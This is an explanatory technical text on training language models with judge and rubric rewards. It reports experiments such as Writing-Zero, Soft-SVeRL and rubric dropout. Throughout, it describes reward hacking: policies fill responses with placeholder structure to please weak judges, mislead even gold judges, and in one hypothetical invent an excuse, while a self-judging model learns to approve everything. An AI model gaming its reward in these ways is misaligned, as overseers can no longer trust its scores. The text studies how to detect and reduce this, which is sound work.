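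In *Writing-Zero*, Alibaba researchers applied a checkable rule to a judge's verdicts instead of to the writing itself. A short story can't be checked against a reference, but a program can check whether a judge's verdict on two stories matches the recorded preference. They used this rule to train a 32-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its criteria and a critique, then scored both pieces. It received a positive reward if it gave the preferred piece the higher score. The rule only compares the two scores, so what it rewards depends entirely on the recorded preferences, including their noise and biases.

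The trained judge then supplied the reward for a writing policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of responses, and the software picked one at random as a temporary reference. Each of the others earned +1 if the judge scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise, and these rewards served directly as the advantages. In a group of 16, the software discarded the prompt if 13 or more verdicts were the same. This is one way to adapt DAPO's filter to a task with no correct answers.

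The judge did only slightly better than chance, picking the preferred text 57.5% of the time on creative and workplace writing and 54.8% on everyday messages. An ordinary reward model trained on more data scored 64.7% and 62.8%. The researchers had stopped the judge's training early because the filter was discarding over 95% of the prompts.

Yet the policy trained with the less accurate judge wrote better. The policy trained from Qwen3-32B-Base with the ordinary reward model and GRPO drifted into unreadable text. On 211 in-house prompts it scored 2.83, against 3.84 for the policy trained with the judge. Its responses also included an average of 417 units of length explaining how well they had met the request, compared with 58 for the other policy. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the policy that produced unreadable text scored 8.87, higher than every other model in the comparison, so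 relying on that benchmark would have led to choosing the worse policy.

The human comparisons matter more than the score on the in-house prompts, because that score comes from yet another reward model. The comparisons used a different pair of policies, both of which had first learned to imitate examples. Readers preferred the judge-trained policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 18, and they called the other 120 ties. If readers had no preference, 46 decisions would split at least that unevenly nearly one time in five. The judge-trained policy had a much clearer lead over the policy from before reinforcement learning, winning 47 to 13. The experiments therefore show that a judge trained with rule-based rewards can improve writing, but they don't establish that readers prefer the results to those from an ordinary reward model. They also don't separate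 the effect of the judge from that of the new algorithm.

### Splitting quality into criteria

A rubric replaces one hard question about quality with several easier ones. For a prompt with K criteria, a judge model decides whether the response satisfies each one (s = 1 or 0), and the reward is the weighted share it satisfies:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Only this arithmetic is a fixed rule. A person or a model chooses the criteria and their weights, and a model decides whether the response meets the criteria.

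In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to judge each requirement separately, using instructions that a program can check exactly. They trained on a judge's verdicts and used the program only for measurement. When a 20-billion-parameter judge assessed whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the fully correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the others. This gives a Youden's J, the factor by which random errors shrink the training signal, of 0.14. When the same judge assessed one requirement at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the satisfied ones and rejected 71.7% of the rest, for a J of 0.59.

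Averaging verdicts on several criteria also reduces variance. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 1/20 with five criteria. Verdicts from one judge on one response are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

The drawback of splitting a reward by requirement is that failed responses can earn partial credit. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3, although a strict user would reject it. Dash and colleagues prove that splitting improves the training signal for failed responses if the partial credit is small enough.

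Training with a reward from judges using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the exact program as the reward raised it to 88.9%, so the judged reward produced about three-quarters as much improvement.

### When a policy learns to satisfy the judge

Longer training on less checkable tasks gave worse results. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge graded these responses to give a proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded them to give the gold score.

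Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. On science prompts, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The training judge's mistakes almost all favored the policy. It rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted never more than 3.1% of the time. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. Many rubrics share general criteria such as good organization, so one habit could raise the reward on thousands of prompts. There seems to have been no such general trick for Zhang's weak unit tests.

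Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. On average this leaves the ranking signal unchanged, but it adds more noise to some advantages than others. Suppose one response leads because of a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another has an equal lead from four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead varies twice as much from step to step as the second. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

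| Prompts | Dropout | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the damage but did not stop it. On science prompts, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about ten points higher than the dropout run's late average, though finding that peak requires the expensive judge. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly too much on the medical prompts. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to game. These comparisons rest on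 one run per setting. Removing similar criteria together improved results further, since otherwise a near-copy of a removed criterion can still reward the same trick.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

The two judges in that experiment used the same criteria, so the gap between their scores measures only wrong verdicts. A rubric can also leave out something people want. Suppose the rubric for the late assignment requires an apology, a new date and a polite tone. A policy could meet all three requirements and still invent a family emergency as an excuse. A perfect judge would give it full marks because the rubric doesn't mention honesty.

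Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this difference mattered. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't satisfy grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judge models that compared responses without seeing any rubric still preferred the base model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. That figure reflects the preferences of those models, not those of patients or doctors, but it does show that training on accurate rubric verdicts can produce responses that look worse to a reader who doesn't have the rubric.

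Dash and colleagues could separate the two errors because their dataset lists the true requirements of every prompt. They varied the judge and the source of the checklist independently and measured IFEval accuracy after 200 steps. The starting model scored 73.9%.

| Judge | Checklist by the starting model | Checklist by DeepSeek-R1 | True requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
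| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| Exact program | – | – | 87.2% |

With the smaller judge and DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the policy scored 4.8 points lower than the one trained with the exact program. Switching to the larger judge recovered 1.6 points, while replacing the checklists with the true requirements recovered 3.5. The larger judge helped most with the poorest checklists, adding 5.9 points. A strong judge can perhaps interpret a badly worded criterion as the prompt intended, so judge errors and checklist errors are not fully separate.

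A judge can also be too weak to improve the model it trains. When the starting model judged responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, accuracy stayed at 73.8%. In another run, Dash and colleagues used the same weights for the policy and the judge, so both changed during training. Accuracy fell to 55.1% by step 400, which they attribute to the model learning to approve nearly everything. Shorter runs that added labelled examples and a penalty for approving too easily avoided this and reached 77.0%.

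In experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversing a rubric's criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some criteria out lowered it gradually. Rubrics also worked better when their writers had a reference answer to consult, with a HealthBench score of 35.9 compared with 32.0 without one.

A stronger judge can make the remaining problem harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against judges that reason before deciding produced responses that also misled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A gap between proxy and gold scores revealed the problem in Yang and colleagues' runs, but it can't do so when the gold judge is misled too. To find what a rubric omits, a developer has to show people the highest-scoring responses without the rubric and ask what is wrong with those responses.
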